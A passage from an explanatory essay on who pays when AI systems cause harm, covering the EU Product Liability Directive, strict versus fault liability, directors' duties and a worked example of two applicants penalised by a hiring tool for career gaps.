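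If the manufacturer no longer has any control over the dog, the parents could argue that it was defective from the start, because nothing stopped it from learning to run dangerously fast. If another company substantially modifies the dog outside the manufacturer's control and sells it, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer.

The parents don't have to understand the software either. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the parents show that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

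The defence for development risks leaves part of the responsibility gap open. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product. Its own ignorance is no excuse if others could have discovered the defect. Whether the defence succeeds again depends on how one describes the defect. It could succeed if the defect is the dog's particular gallop, which nobody could have discovered in January, but not if the defect is the lack of a speed limit, which anyone could have discovered.

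National laws may differ on this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Someone injured by an undiscoverable defect could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. When Reed Smith counted in the summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) reported similar progress in September. Several countries planned to act in the autumn, so claimants should check their own country's law. People generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company. Where a country is late, they may have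 to rely on its older law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The directive doesn't help most people whom AI treats unfairly. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover losing the chance of a job, for example.

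The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people suing on the basis of fault, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development, when a model can already do harm, as in the Medicare incident.

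### Fault or strict liability

Under strict liability, a person harmed in a way nobody foresaw can get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. But the rule can have perverse effects if it applies to machines and not to the people they replace.

Suppose a hospital can have either doctors or an AI system read its scans. The doctors would seriously harm 40 patients a year, five of them through negligence, and the system would harm ten. If the hospital is liable only for negligence by the doctors but for all harm by the system, it must compensate five patients if it uses doctors and ten if it uses the system. It would then have a financial reason to choose the doctors, who harm four times as many people. If it were liable only for negligence in both cases, it would probably choose the system, but most of the ten patients would get nothing. Strict liability in both cases, which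 means paying for all harm whether or not anyone was negligent, would give the hospital an incentive to choose the safer option and would compensate everyone harmed, but it would make healthcare more expensive.

The best argument for strict liability is that developers know much more about their systems than courts do. In a negligence case, a judge can ask only about precautions that somebody has thought of. A developer that pays for all the harm its system causes has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has described yet. This argument is strongest when the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, as with the robot dog's speed, and weaker when the harm depends mostly on how a customer uses the system.

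When a company has to pay for harm, it may seek reimbursement from its directors. Their liability depends on fault, and courts generally give them a lot of freedom if they make informed decisions in good faith. *Ownership and Trust* (2024), by Katja Langenbucher, a professor of company law in Frankfurt, examines how AI affects these duties. Directors have to own their decisions, but they may also trust advice from staff and outside experts. AI makes this harder because directors can ask an expert to explain a conclusion but may not get a real explanation from a model.

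A board that bought the hiring tool after asking how the developer tests each new version would probably not be at fault for the career-gap penalty. If a board let a model decide whether to close a factory and then approved the result without discussion, it would be in a much weaker position, because courts protect directors' business judgement and these directors would not have exercised any.

### Who pays the applicant with a career gap

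Suppose two applicants, Maya and Ruth, each spent three years caring for a child, and the third retraining takes eight points off both their scores. Maya scores 37 instead of 45, so the tool rejects her, which is an AI-made decision. Ruth ranks 120th instead of 45th, and the recruiter makes an AI-informed decision not to invite her after reading her application and score.

| Type of claim | Who might pay Maya? | Who might pay Ruth? |
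|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The employer, and in the US perhaps the supplier | The employer. The supplier has a better defence. |
| Breach of EU or UK data protection law | The employer, if it broke the rules on solely automated decisions and this caused her damage | The employer, but only if it broke some other rule |
| Negligence | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| EU product liability | Nobody, unless the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury | The same |

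The label makes little difference to a discrimination claim against the employer. More women than men take career breaks to look after children, so both applicants could argue that the penalty disadvantages women, and the employer would have to justify it. Judging by the numbers above, proving the disadvantage from one employer's figures might be difficult. Blaming the recruiter for Ruth's rejection would usually make the recruiter what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

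A claim can succeed even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, but the employer may have to pay less. Under Title VII, the main US employment discrimination statute, people who prove only disparate impact can recover lost pay but not damages for distress. In Britain, a tribunal must consider other remedies before awarding compensation for unintentional indirect discrimination.

The label could matter more in a claim against the supplier. Under the theory in *Mobley*, Workday is most at risk of liability where its tool rejected applicants for the employer, as the tool did with Maya. Ruth's recruiter made a real choice, so the supplier could argue that nobody delegated her rejection to it. But the court's reasoning also covered software that takes part in a decision by recommending candidates, so Ruth might still succeed.

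Whether a decision is labelled AI-informed or AI-made matters most in data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules, and UK law is similar. An employer that broke the rules on solely automated decisions when it rejected Maya may owe her compensation, even if it treated Ruth lawfully.

A negligence claim would probably fail for both, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The closest precedent in England is *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer who writes a careless reference can be liable to the person it describes. A score is a little like a reference, but the developer of a hiring tool has never employed the applicants or had any other relationship with them.

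The label has little to do with how much each applicant lost. If the job pays £30,000 a year and each of the 50 people invited to interview has a 2% chance of getting it, an interview is worth about £600 in expected first-year pay. The recruiter invited 47 of the top 50 applicants but only three of the other 350, so the penalty cut Ruth's chance of an interview from about 94% to about 1% and cost her roughly £560. Maya would have been near the bottom of the recruiter's list even without the penalty, so she lost about £5.

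Maya therefore has more legal routes to compensation, although Ruth lost about 100 times as much. An award for injured feelings could be larger than either loss, but few people would go to court alone over £560. For most applicants like Ruth, being able to bring their claims together, as the 15,000 people suing Workday hope to, will matter more than whether the decision was AI-made or AI-informed.
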